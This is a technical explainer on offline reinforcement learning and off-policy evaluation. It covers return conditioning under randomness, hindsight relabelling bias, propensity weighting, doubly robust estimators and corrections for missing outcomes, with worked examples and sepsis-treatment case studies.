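Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half the log comes from a nearly optimal player and half from one that stacks pieces in that column, relying on the opponent to make that mistake. In a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the player scores 1 for making a tile worth 128. The best possible average is 1 in all three tasks.

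| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's results table gives return conditioning a score of 0.8 on Connect Four, but its text gives a maximum of 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games. A version with a simpler network scored 0.24, so 0.2 is probably right. Each score is an average of only three training runs, which makes the gap between ESPER and conservative Q-learning on 2048 less certain than the other gaps. Return conditioning did no better on 2048 with 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them, which fits the theory that a shortage of data is not the problem.

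ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that training networks against each other can be sensitive to the settings. They found that ESPER performs about as well as the Decision Transformer on tasks without randomness, where each episode can form its own cluster, so the cluster's average return is just that episode's return.

### How much randomness is too much?

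Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a limit on how far return conditioning can fall short of its target. Consider episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the largest chance, at any step, that the environment departs from its usual response. Let α be the smallest share of logged episodes, from any starting state, whose return equals the target. If the program lowers the target by each reward it receives, as the Decision Transformer does, then

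average target − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

For example, suppose each episode has ten steps, each step has a 0.1% chance of a surprise, and 10% of logged episodes reached the target. The shortfall is then at most 1.2, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 10. If only 1% of episodes reached the target, the limit is 10.2, which exceeds the whole range of returns and so guarantees nothing. This is a problem for anyone hoping to outperform the log, because ambitious targets are usually rare. With no randomness, the shortfall is zero, so a learner that targets the best achievable return is optimal if the log contains that return.

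Sometimes no choice of target will help. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, the better action earns a reward of 1 with a probability of 90% but makes up only 10% of the log. The worse action earns 1 with a probability of 10% and makes up the rest. The two actions produce equally many wins, so a learner with a target of 1 picks each half the time. It wins 50% of the time, compared with 18% in the log and 90% for always choosing the better action. Rewards here are only 0 or 1, so an action's chance of winning is the same as its expected return. The learner falls short of 90% because success conditioning weights each action's chance of winning by how often the action appears in the log, which usually limits how far it shifts toward rare actions.

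Return conditioning also has a weakness unrelated to luck. Suppose one courier drives the first half of a route very well and another drives the second half very well. A method that estimates value functions can join the two halves, which researchers call stitching. Return conditioning generally cannot, even with unlimited data, because it judges each action by the return of the whole episode. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a task without randomness in which return conditioning needs on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes of H steps each, or about ten billion when H is 20, to prefer the better first action.

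Setting a target above any return in the log causes a different failure, a lack of overlap with the data. In tests on a simulated walking robot, Nguyen and colleagues found that RvS's performance dropped sharply when it had learned from a poor log and the target was too high, while the Decision Transformer's stayed steady. They suspected that the Decision Transformer's network could ignore an implausible target. When they merged the target with the state to prevent this, its performance was no longer steady. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) instead describes a method that learns which returns are plausible and picks a high one within that range. Higher targets generally helped in its experiments, but the most extreme setting could hurt. Keeping the target within the range of the data does not prevent luck from being mistaken for skill, since the winning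 gamble in the gambling task is also in the data.

Common benchmarks do little to expose that problem. Paster and colleagues point out that simulated locomotion and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so, so repeating the actions of a high-scoring episode will probably produce another high score. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) proposes a newer return-conditioned method but still evaluates it mainly on simulated locomotion and maze tasks of this kind. Good scores on such tasks are weak evidence about how a method will perform in driving or conversation, where other people's behaviour is unpredictable.

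*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that the policies and values learned by this family of methods change continuously, in a specific mathematical sense, as an environment moves away from being deterministic. A small enough amount of randomness therefore has only a small effect on them. The bound above behaves the same way if α stays fixed while ε shrinks.

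### Separating choices from chance

Yang and colleagues take an approach similar to ESPER's, but their policy conditions on a learned code z that summarises the rest of the episode. The code may carry information about future actions. It must carry none about rewards or next states beyond what the history and the current action already reveal:

MI(r_t ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0 and MI(s_{t+1} ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0

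MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. To use the policy, a program draws many candidate codes, predicts the expected return for each with a value function, and picks the one with the highest. This policy can give separate codes to two different behaviours with the same average return, which ESPER's policy can blend together.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the task with 90% and 10% actions and on less extreme versions. With 1,000 samples, it performed almost as well as possible, while return conditioning still favored neither action. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. Their method performed about as well as the Decision Transformer when 30% of the logged actions were random, and better when 50% or 70% were.

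They prove that the policy's true expected return equals the predicted return, assuming perfect training and a log whose rewards and transitions match those of the real environment. Log A violates the second assumption because it is missing most of the risky failures. A method that separated choices from chance perfectly would always choose the risky option, because it looks better in that log. It would succeed 40% of the time, compared with 52% for imitating the log's successes. ESPER and the method of Yang and colleagues correct the selection that a learner introduces by conditioning on an outcome, but they cannot detect selection already present in the data.

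### Failures relabelled as successes

Luck also causes errors when a learner reuses its failed attempts. Hindsight experience replay (HER) treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever outcome it reached. Imitating these relabelled attempts can average policies meant for different goals, as the earlier courier example showed. HER instead trains a value function, and its characteristic error is overrating risky actions.

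In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) demonstrate this by giving the agent an extra action that sends it to a random place and freezes it there for the rest of the episode. Wherever the agent lands, HER treats the action as a good way of getting there. They prove that HER overestimates the action's value for every goal, and in their experiments HER learned to choose the action every time. They also prove that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable, which may explain its good record in robotics.

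*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes the error as survivorship bias. In its example, a robot can take a short path through a square that has a 75% chance of stopping it, or a longer, safe path. When a goal can be reached only by getting through the square, relabelling assigns that goal only to attempts that survived, so the crossing always succeeds in the relabelled data, although the true rate is 25%. HER learned to take the short path and reached the goal less often than ordinary Q-learning did.

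Their formula for the bias shows that relabelling multiplies the apparent probability of moving to a next state s′ by approximately

P(goal reached later | s′) / P(goal reached later | s, a)

This ratio is 4 for surviving the square, so 25% becomes 100%. The correction weights each sample by roughly the inverse of the ratio, so a surviving attempt would count for about a quarter as much. The exact inverse is undefined when the goal is unreachable from s′, so the method mixes in some goals drawn at random from all possible ones.

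They also keep every weight between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c, because extreme weights make the estimates noisy. In most of their environments, the remaining bias was negligible when c was above 1, but the robots performed best with c at about 0.3. At that setting no weight can fall below 0.77, well above the 0.25 needed in the example, so the best results came with some of the bias left in place.

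## How does propensity weighting correct for selection, and what does it cost?

Schramm and colleagues' correction, which gives an over-represented attempt less weight, is a variant of a method from survey statistics that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. The method is now called inverse propensity weighting or, in reinforcement learning, importance sampling. It can correct for selection in a log of decisions, as long as someone knows the relevant probabilities and none of them is zero. The weighting makes estimates noisier, because a few records then represent many.

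### Why dividing by a probability works

Propensity weighting scores an episode with return r and selection probability e as r/e if it is in the log and as 0 if it is missing. The expected score is e × r/e + (1 − e) × 0, which is r. The average score over all the episodes that took place therefore equals their average return in expectation, however much e varies between episodes.

Off-policy evaluation applies the same cancellation to actions. For a single decision, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the estimate for a new policy π as

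V_IPS = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The sum runs over the n logged decisions. The behaviour policy takes action a with probability π₀, so the expected contribution of that action is π₀ × (π/π₀) × Q, or π × Q. Summing over actions gives the new policy's expected reward. For example, if the new policy takes the safe option twice as often as the behaviour policy did, each logged episode where the safe option was taken counts twice.

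The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are right and the behaviour policy gives some probability to every action the new policy might take. This means that estimates from many such logs would average out to the true value, but the estimate from any one log can still be far off.

### Correcting log A

In log A, each of the 400 risky successes has a weight of 1, and each of the 120 risky failures has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The weighted total is 400 + 600 = 1,000 episodes, of which 400 are successes, so the weighted success rate returns to 40%. Strictly, the method divides by the number of risky episodes that took place, which is missing from log A. Dividing by the sum of the weights works because the sum estimates that number.

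The weighted records are less informative than they look, because the 120 failures now carry more than half of the total weight. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (400 × 1² + 120 × 5²) ≈ 294

The 520 risky records therefore give about as much precision as 294 equally weighted ones. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) reports this effective sample size with its estimates and warns when it is low. For log A, weighting raises the standard error from 1.8 to about 2.5 percentage points, a small increase compared with the 37-point error it removes.

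A bigger worry is that the 20% recording rate cannot be estimated from log A itself. Suppose an auditor tracks down 50 failures of the risky option by other means and finds 10 of them in the log. The estimated recording rate is then 20%, with a standard error of 5.7 points. A rate one standard error lower or higher would give a corrected success rate of 32% or 46%. The uncertainty about the weight is therefore much larger than the uncertainty from the log, and a longer log would not reduce it. The ranking of the options is more reliable than the corrected success rate, because the risky option looks better than the safe one only if the assumed recording rate is above 45%.

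### Choosing an action and recording the episode

One of the two formulas above divides by the probability that the episode entered the log, and the other divides by the probability that the behaviour policy chose the action. Standard off-policy methods correct only for the choice of action and assume that the log contains everything that happened afterwards.

A policy that takes the risky option 90% of the time has a true success rate of 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42%. To evaluate this policy from log A, where the original choices were evenly split, we use action weights of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for risky episodes and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for safe ones.

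| Weights used | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Action only | 74% |
| Recording only | 50% |
| Both, multiplied together | 42% |

The action weights alone make the estimate worse, because they give more weight to the option whose failures are missing. The recording weights alone correctly recover the success rate of the original choices, but that isn't the rate being estimated. With both sets of weights, a risky failure counts 1.8 × 5 = 9 times, and the 1,520 records have an effective sample size of 362.

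Sometimes a single decision both selects the action and determines whether the outcome can be observed. For example, a judge who grants parole also makes it possible to see whether the person reoffends. For such cases, *Active Learning with Logged Data* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2018) weights each outcome by one over the probability that the decision revealed it. This paper assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features, and selection that violates this assumption needs other methods.

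Yan and colleagues point out that the variance of the weighted estimate grows in proportion to one over the smallest probability of seeing an outcome, so it may be better to ignore the old log. They propose collecting some new outcomes where the log has few, then pooling the two sources and dividing each record by the combined chance of seeing such a case in either. Suppose a log of 1,000 cases includes the outcome for only 1% of some kind of person, and researchers then follow up 1,000 new cases completely. Weighting the sources separately would count an old record of that kind 100 times and a new one once, whereas pooling counts each about twice. The pooled estimate is still unbiased, and it always has a lower variance than either weighting the sources separately or discarding the log.

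### Clipping, normalising and modelling

Most refinements of propensity weighting accept a little bias, or rely on an extra model, in exchange for less noise. The simplest is to clip the weights at some maximum M:

V_clip = (1/n) × Σ min(wᵢ, M) × rᵢ

A small M gives a stable estimate with a large bias. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) uses a similar method, which replaces any propensity below a floor τ with τ. The paper shows that if the propensities are correct and rewards are never negative, the estimate is on average no higher than the true value. Actions the behaviour policy rarely took look worse than they are, which is a fairly benign error for someone deciding whether to deploy a new policy.

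Dividing by the sum of the weights removes that guarantee. If an analyst clips the weights in log A at 3, the effective sample size rises from 294 to 390, but the estimated success rate of the risky option rises from 40% to 53%. The rare records in this log are failures, so reducing their weight makes the option look better than it is.

Dividing by the sum of the weights is called self-normalisation:

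V_SN = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose people choose between the safe and risky options 100 times by tossing a coin, and by luck they choose the safe one 60 times, with 36 successes. For a policy that always takes the safe option, V_IPS is 2 × 36 / 100, or 72%. The weights add up to 120 instead of the expected 100. The self-normalised estimate divides by this total, giving 2 × 36 / 120, or 60%. It always lies within the range of the observed rewards, whereas V_IPS can exceed 100%, but it has a small bias that vanishes as the log grows.

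Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that another correction does at least as well in large samples. It subtracts a baseline β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

V_β = β + (1/n) × Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − β)

In large samples, self-normalisation is equivalent to setting β to the new policy's true value. The best β is the covariance of w and wr divided by the variance of w, which usually differs from that value. For the complete record of safe and risky choices and a policy that takes the safe option 90% of the time, self-normalisation cuts the variance of V_IPS by 39%, and the best β cuts the remaining variance by only 0.3%. Jeunen and Gupta expect the best β to help more when the two policies differ a lot, but they still regard self-normalisation as a convenient default for very small samples.

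A doubly robust estimate uses a model of the rewards as well as the propensities. The model r̂ predicts the reward of each action in each state. Used alone, it gives what researchers call the direct method, which averages the predicted rewards of the actions the new policy would take. The doubly robust version corrects those predictions with the weighted errors that the model makes on the log:

V_DR = (1/n) × Σ [ r̂(sᵢ, π) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

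Here r̂(s, π) is the predicted reward averaged over the new policy's actions. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the average of Δ × (1 − ϱ), where Δ is the model's error and ϱ is the true propensity divided by the estimated one. If either the model or the propensities are right, one factor is zero, so the bias is zero.

For example, suppose the true average reward is 0.5, the model overestimates it by 0.1, and the estimated propensities are 25% too high, so that ϱ is 0.8. The direct method and propensity weighting are each off by 0.1, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.02. Multiplying the errors in the model and the propensities helps only when at least one is small. If the estimated propensities are a third of the true ones, ϱ is 3, and the doubly robust estimate is off by twice as much as the direct method.

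Even when the propensities are correct, a decent model reduces the noise, because the weights multiply the model's errors instead of the full rewards. Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public classification datasets, hiding the outcome of every label except one chosen at random. Across 500 repetitions, the direct method had a large bias, while propensity weighting and the doubly robust method had none, and the doubly robust estimates were less noisy. These tests used the true propensities, so they show the reduction in noise but don't test the protection against wrong propensities.

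Log A lacks that protection. A model trained on the log would predict a 77% success rate for the risky option, because the missing failures distort the model too. The doubly robust estimate is then right only if the 20% recording rate is right, as with ordinary weighting.

### Weights over a whole episode

An episode with many decisions needs a weight for the whole sequence of actions. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the return by the product of the ratios π/π₀ from every step. This product quickly becomes extreme as the number of steps grows.

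Suppose the behaviour policy tosses a coin between two actions at every step, and the policy being evaluated always takes the first. Over ten steps, one episode in 1,024 matches the evaluated policy. Matching episodes get a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and all others get a weight of zero. The table gives the approximate effective sample size from 10,000 episodes, calculated as 10,000 divided by the average squared weight, for this policy and two that are closer to the behaviour policy.

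| Steps in the episode | First action 60% of the time | First action 90% of the time | First action always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,615 | 6,098 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 6,756 | 71 | 10 |
| 20 | 4,564 | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| 100 | 198 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

A policy that differs only slightly from the old one can still be evaluated over a hundred steps, though the log's effective sample size falls by a factor of 50. If the policy is very different, evaluation becomes infeasible after twenty steps. Probabilities of recording multiply in the same way. If a patient has a 90% chance each day of staying in the record, only 12% of patients remain after 20 days, and each must be weighted to represent about eight patients.

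One improvement weights each reward by the ratios up to that step only, since later actions cannot affect a reward that has already arrived. Jiang and Li go further and apply the doubly robust correction at every step, working backwards from the end of the episode:

V_DR(t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × [ r_t + γ V_DR(t + 1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

V̂ and Q̂ are estimated value functions for the new policy, and ρ_t is the ratio for step t alone. Setting V̂ and Q̂ to zero reduces the formula to the step-by-step weighting just described. Good estimates shrink the term in brackets, which the ratios multiply.

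They cannot eliminate the variance, however. In Jiang and Li's variance formula, even a perfect Q̂ leaves the noise from random rewards and random changes of state, and the squared ratios magnify that noise. Jiang and Li also prove that in certain settings their estimator matches the lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. Reducing the variance further in those settings requires accepting some bias or assuming more about the environment.

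### Estimated propensities

A recommender that picks items at random can save the probability of each pick, but doctors don't record the probability of each treatment they choose. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that the behaviour policy is often unknown in practice, and that estimating it biases the weighted estimate.

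Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating propensities from the same data often gives a lower mean squared error than using the true ones. In the coin-tossing example, people took the safe option 60 times out of 100, so its estimated propensity is 0.6. Dividing by this instead of the true 0.5 gives a success rate of 36 / 0.6 / 100, or 60%, which corrects for the chance excess of safe choices.

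*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains why estimating propensities from the whole history of an episode can help even when the behaviour policy depended only on the current state. A longer history lowers the variance in large samples but increases the bias in small ones.

An error of a given size in a propensity distorts the estimate most when the propensity is small. Strehl and colleagues show that the error in the estimate can be up to 1/τ times the error in the propensity, where τ is the floor applied to estimated propensities. If an action's true propensity is 0.06, its estimated propensity is 0.05 and its reward is always 1, the estimate averages 1.2 instead of 1.

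Analysts can also apply propensity weighting to logs from systems that never randomise. Suppose a site showed one advertisement all Monday and another all Tuesday. An analyst can treat each advertisement as having had a 50% chance of being shown, but only if the visitors on the two days were alike.

### How the estimators perform in tests

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues ran thousands of experiments with 33 estimators in eight simulated environments. No estimator was consistently the best. The table lists the five that most often came within 10% of the best result.

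| Method | How it works | Near the top |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | Combines doubly robust estimates with a learned value function, choosing where in the episode to switch | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Learns the new policy's value function by regression | 23.7% |
| Infinite-horizon method | Weights states by how much more often the new policy visits them | 19.0% |
| Weighted doubly robust with fitted Q evaluation | Self-normalises the weights in the doubly robust formula | 17.8% |
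| MAGIC with Q(λ) | As in the first row, with a value function learned over several steps at a time | 17.3% |

None of the five relies only on multiplying action ratios. Among the methods that do, the self-normalised versions were usually more accurate than the unbiased ones, and the version that also weights each reward separately tended to be best.

The doubly robust family had a clear advantage over direct methods when the model was badly wrong, for instance because the data left out part of the state, or when data was plentiful. Direct methods often did better when the environment was random, the policies were very different, or the behaviour policy was estimated from little data. In Enduro, an Atari driving game with episodes of 1,000 steps, no direct method convincingly beat the uncorrected average of the logged returns.

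Voloshin and colleagues also present evidence that the difference between policies can matter more than episode length, contrary to the common view that length matters most. Starting from short episodes and similar policies, they lengthened the episodes in one test and made the policies more different in another, so that both tests had the same worst-case product of ratios. The errors grew about tenfold with longer episodes and about a hundredfold with more different policies.

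All of these experiments had overlap and complete episodes, so they are good evidence about correcting for the choice of actions. But they did not test logs that lose episodes because of how those episodes ended.

### When a learner exploits the weights

The discussion so far assumes that the new policy was fixed before anyone looked at the log. If a learner instead searches the log for the policy with the highest weighted estimate, it can raise the estimate by manipulating the weights. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this propensity overfitting.

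In their example, restated here in terms of rewards, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs. A matching output earns 2 and any other output earns 1, so no policy can average more than 2. The behaviour policy picks outputs at random, so each output has a propensity of 0.01. If each input appears in the log at most once, a flexible learner can adopt a policy that repeats the logged output for each input. Every record then has a weight of 100, and this policy's estimated value is at least 100.

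Subtracting 2 from every reward, so that the rewards become 0 and −1, doesn't change which policy is best. But the learner can now raise its estimated value by avoiding the logged outputs. If it avoids all of them, every weight is zero and the estimate is 0, the highest possible value.

An average weight far from 1 is a sign of this problem. Swaminathan and Joachims checked the average for the method from their earlier paper, *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), which clips the weights and penalises policies whose estimates are noisy. On a dataset with 22 possible labels per item, the average weight was 2.8 when they shifted the scores to one side of zero and 0.000 when they shifted them to the other. With the second shift, the learner got an average of 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong, which is worse than random guessing. With self-normalisation, the average weight was about 0.94 for both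 shifts, and the learner got about 2.1 labels wrong. The noise penalty was still necessary. Without it, the self-normalised learner got 3.6 labels wrong, slightly more than the behaviour policy's 3.4.

A learner can also exploit self-normalisation. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a recommender whose actions lie on a continuous scale, only part of which the log covers. If the learner moves its policy to the edge of that part or beyond, the sum of the weights shrinks, and dividing by a smaller sum raises the estimate.

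*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) identifies a subtler selection effect, which the learner can introduce even when the log is complete. In a hospital, for example, very sick patients tend to have poor outcomes whatever the treatment. If the learner picks treatments for them that do not appear in their records, those patients get zero weight, and the estimate describes only the healthier patients.

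They illustrate this with an artificial problem. In half of the situations, one action earns 1 and the rest earn 0. In the other half, every action earns either −1 or −5. The best policy averages 0. A learner that avoids every logged action with a reward of zero or less keeps only the records that earned 1, so its policy has an estimated value of 1. If there are many actions and the policy chooses randomly among the unlogged ones, it would really average about −1.5.

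Liu and colleagues explain why the usual safeguards can miss this:

- Testing the policy on held-out records fails if the sick patients drop out of those as well.
- Shifting the rewards has no effect on a self-normalised estimate.
- A penalty for noise barely registers when the policy avoids only a small group of patients.

The average weight for each kind of patient should be close to 1. The average over the whole log can also look normal even when some of these averages are far from 1.

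Liu and colleagues' remedy allows the policy to take an action only if the log contains that action for a similar state. They tested it on a simulator of brain tumour treatment, where random treatment scores 0 and the best known policy scores 100. Their method scored 96, and its estimate from held-out data was within about 1 point of that. Two other weighting methods scored about 77, and their estimates were 16 points too high. When Liu and colleagues changed the simulator so that the current state contained everything relevant, a cautious method based on value functions did best, scoring nearly 100, while theirs scored 90.

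They also applied the method to the hospital records of 14,971 sepsis patients. On the test patients, its estimated score was 92, compared with 81 for the clinicians' actual decisions, and the effective sample size was 437 out of 2,995. This is weaker evidence than the simulator results, because nobody treated patients with the new policy and the score is a weighted estimate. The score also depends on estimated propensities. With two other models of the clinicians' behaviour, it was 86 and 89, which reduces the method's apparent advantage over the clinicians from 11 points to as little as 5.

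An accurate estimator is therefore not enough to learn a good policy. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking* notes, based on its own results, that the estimator best at evaluating a policy need not produce the strongest policy.

### When the selection probability is zero

Weighted estimates become less precise as the selection probability falls, and weighting stops working when that probability is zero. If log A had kept 1% of the risky failures, it would contain about six, each with a weight of 100. The estimate would still be right on average, but the effective sample size would be 17 and the standard error about 10 points. If it had kept none, the log would show 400 successes out of 400, and weighting could not correct this because there would be no risky failures to weight.

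The same applies to actions that the behaviour policy never took. Suppose a new policy sends couriers through the tunnel on 30% of runs, the log contains no tunnel runs, and the tunnel would succeed 80% of the time. V_IPS then treats the tunnel as if it always failed, which leaves 0.3 × 80%, or 24 percentage points, out of the new policy's estimated success rate. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) derives the general result that the expected reward on the missing actions determines the bias. When rewards are negative, an untried action looks better than it is because it counts as zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that learning from such logs "can fail catastrophically".

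Self-normalisation in effect assumes that the tunnel does as well as the average of the new policy's other routes. A doubly robust estimate uses the model's prediction for the tunnel, with no tunnel runs to correct it. The log can lack tunnel runs by chance even when every propensity is above zero. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking* points out that if none of the logged actions matches the new policy, the doubly robust estimate is just the model's prediction.

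Many systems follow fixed rules, which give every action but one a probability of zero. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases near the boundary of such a rule. If a lender approves everyone with a credit score of 600 or more, applicants with 599 and 601 are nearly identical but receive different decisions, almost as if by chance. Comparing their outcomes shows how the decision affects people near the cut-off. Applying the result to someone with a score of 450 requires another assumption, because the log contains no approved applicants who resemble that person.

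## What can be recovered when the missing outcomes differ from the recorded ones?

Weighting could correct log A only because we already knew that people record 20% of risky failures. Analysts who don't know such a rate need other information, such as a second variable that is correlated with the outcome, or the fact that several people made the decisions.

The methods analysts can use depend on why the missing outcomes differ from the recorded ones. Sometimes the outcome affects whether it is recorded, as when people prefer not to report a failure. In other cases, an earlier decision prevents the outcome from happening, as when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, perhaps for reasons not in the file.

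### Patients who leave the record

Wang and colleagues studied patients who drop out partway through an episode. The simplest estimate, called the complete-case estimate, uses only the recorded steps. It relies on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to what follows one step later:

Q^π(s, a) = average of [ r + γ V^π(s′) ] over steps that start with action a in state s

This estimate still converges to the right value when data are missing at random. For example, if older patients tend to leave early, the record contains fewer of their steps, but the remaining steps show what usually follows a given treatment in an older patient. If patients instead go home as soon as they improve, the recorded steps contain too few improvements, and treatments look worse than they are.

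In a simulation where higher rewards made dropout more likely, the complete-case method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 episodes. With 1,000 episodes they contained it only 82% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around a wrong value. When dropout depended only on recorded information, they contained it 97% of the time with 500 episodes and 94% with 1,000.

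Wang and colleagues propose correcting for dropout by weighting each recorded step by 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the probability that the patient drops out at that point. But λ depends on the next reward and state, which are missing for everyone who dropped out. To estimate it, they need a shadow variable, a recorded quantity that is related to the outcome but is independent of whether the step is recorded, given the state, action and outcome.

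Suppose log A had a row for each of the 1,000 risky attempts, with a blank where nobody reported the outcome, and a column showing whether the person had practised. Practice makes success more likely, but we assume it does not affect how willing people are to report a given result.

| | Practised | Unpractised |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded successes | 300 | 100 |
| Recorded failures | 40 | 80 |
| Outcome missing | 160 | 320 |

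Let each recorded success stand for w₁ attempts and each recorded failure for w₂. The weighted records must add up to 500 people in each column:

300 w₁ + 40 w₂ = 500

100 w₁ + 80 w₂ = 500

The only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5. An analyst can therefore work out from the log that people reported every success and a fifth of the failures, which gives a corrected success rate of 40%. Wang and colleagues solve a general version of these equations by choosing the dropout model so that the average of [η/(1 − λ) − 1] × h(S, A, Z) is zero. Here η is 1 for a recorded step and 0 for a missing one, Z is the shadow variable, and h is a set of functions the analyst picks. In the example, h would indicate the column.

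The estimate is reliable only if the assumption about practice holds. Suppose practised people report 15% of their failures and unpractised people 22.5%. The log then contains 30 and 90 failures, the weights are 1.25 and 4.17, and the estimated success rate is 50%. Nothing in the log looks wrong. If the reporting rates were 25% and 17.5% instead, the weight for successes would be 0.63, which is impossible because each recorded success represents at least one actual success. The data can therefore sometimes show that a shadow variable is invalid, but never that it is valid.

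Wang and colleagues applied the method to hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 72% of the patients had no complete record of the 48 hours under study, mostly because they left intensive care early. The researchers used an earlier score on a consciousness scale as the shadow variable, which assumes that this score is unrelated to discharge once the more recent scores are known. That assumption would be false if doctors waited for a steady recovery before discharging patients.

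Weighting barely changed the estimates. The estimated value of one learned policy rose from 5.00 to 5.12, with a standard error of about 0.6, and the true value is unknown. To test weighting against a known answer, the researchers took 4,490 complete records and cut some of them short by a rule they chose. The estimated value of the doctors' policy was 1.08 from the complete records, 0.50 from the complete cases left after shortening, and 0.99 after weighting. This is weak evidence because the standard errors were about 0.5, although estimates for three learned policies followed the same pattern. Dropout lowered all four complete-case estimates by similar amounts, between 0.57 and 0.72, so it did not change the ranking of the policies.

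### Recovering a reward from the next state

A patient who drops out leaves no next state, so the shadow variable has to come from elsewhere. Often, though, only the reward is missing. A patient who feels worse may skip a questionnaire about quality of life while the hospital goes on recording laboratory results. For such records, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the next state as the shadow variable. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions.) Their main assumptions are these:

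- Given the current state, action and reward, the chance of recording the reward does not depend on later states or rewards.
- Among steps with a recorded reward, the next state carries information about the reward beyond what the current state and action reveal.
- Every possible reward has some chance of appearing in the record.
- The next state varies with the reward in enough different ways, a condition called completeness. With three possible rewards, for example, two possible next states would usually be too few.

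Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, there is a bridge function b that turns the next state into a stand-in for the reward:

E[ b(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1}) | R_t, S_t, A_t ] = R_t

Among all steps with the same state, action and reward, the average of b must equal that reward. The first assumption makes it possible to find b from the recorded rewards alone, because it implies that the next state is related to the reward in the same way whether or not the reward is recorded.

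The table above can illustrate this if its columns show people's spirits the next morning, good or poor, instead of practice. Of the recorded successes, 75% led to good spirits, compared with a third of the recorded failures. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the bridge must satisfy

3/4 × b(good) + 1/4 × b(poor) = 1

1/3 × b(good) + 2/3 × b(poor) = 0

which gives b(good) = 1.6 and b(poor) = −0.8. Half of all 1,000 people were in good spirits, so the average of b is 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. This is the true success rate, and finding it did not require the reporting rate.

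Neither 1.6 nor −0.8 is a possible outcome for any one person, and the values become more extreme as the next state becomes less informative about the outcome. If good spirits followed 55% of successes and 45% of failures, the values would be 5.5 and −4.5, and small errors in those percentages could cause a large error in the estimate.

Wei and colleagues fill in the missing rewards with the estimated bridge and then run fitted Q evaluation backwards from the last step. They tested this on 13,943 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, using the first ten four-hour periods of each. Each state had 48 features, and each action was one of 25 combinations of doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was the improvement in the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure.

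Wei and colleagues simulated the missingness by hiding between 20% and 80% of a complete set of rewards, using a rule that made improvements more likely to stay visible. The reference value comes from fitted Q evaluation on the complete rewards, and the last four columns give each method's error relative to it.

| Rewards missing | Reference value | Bridge | Weighting | Naive (recorded rewards only) | Imputation |
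|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.59 | 3.27 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 0.58 | 2.77 | 3.00 | 6.74 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 1.35 | 4.64 | 4.87 | 10.71 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 2.66 | 9.59 | 9.44 | 17.70 |

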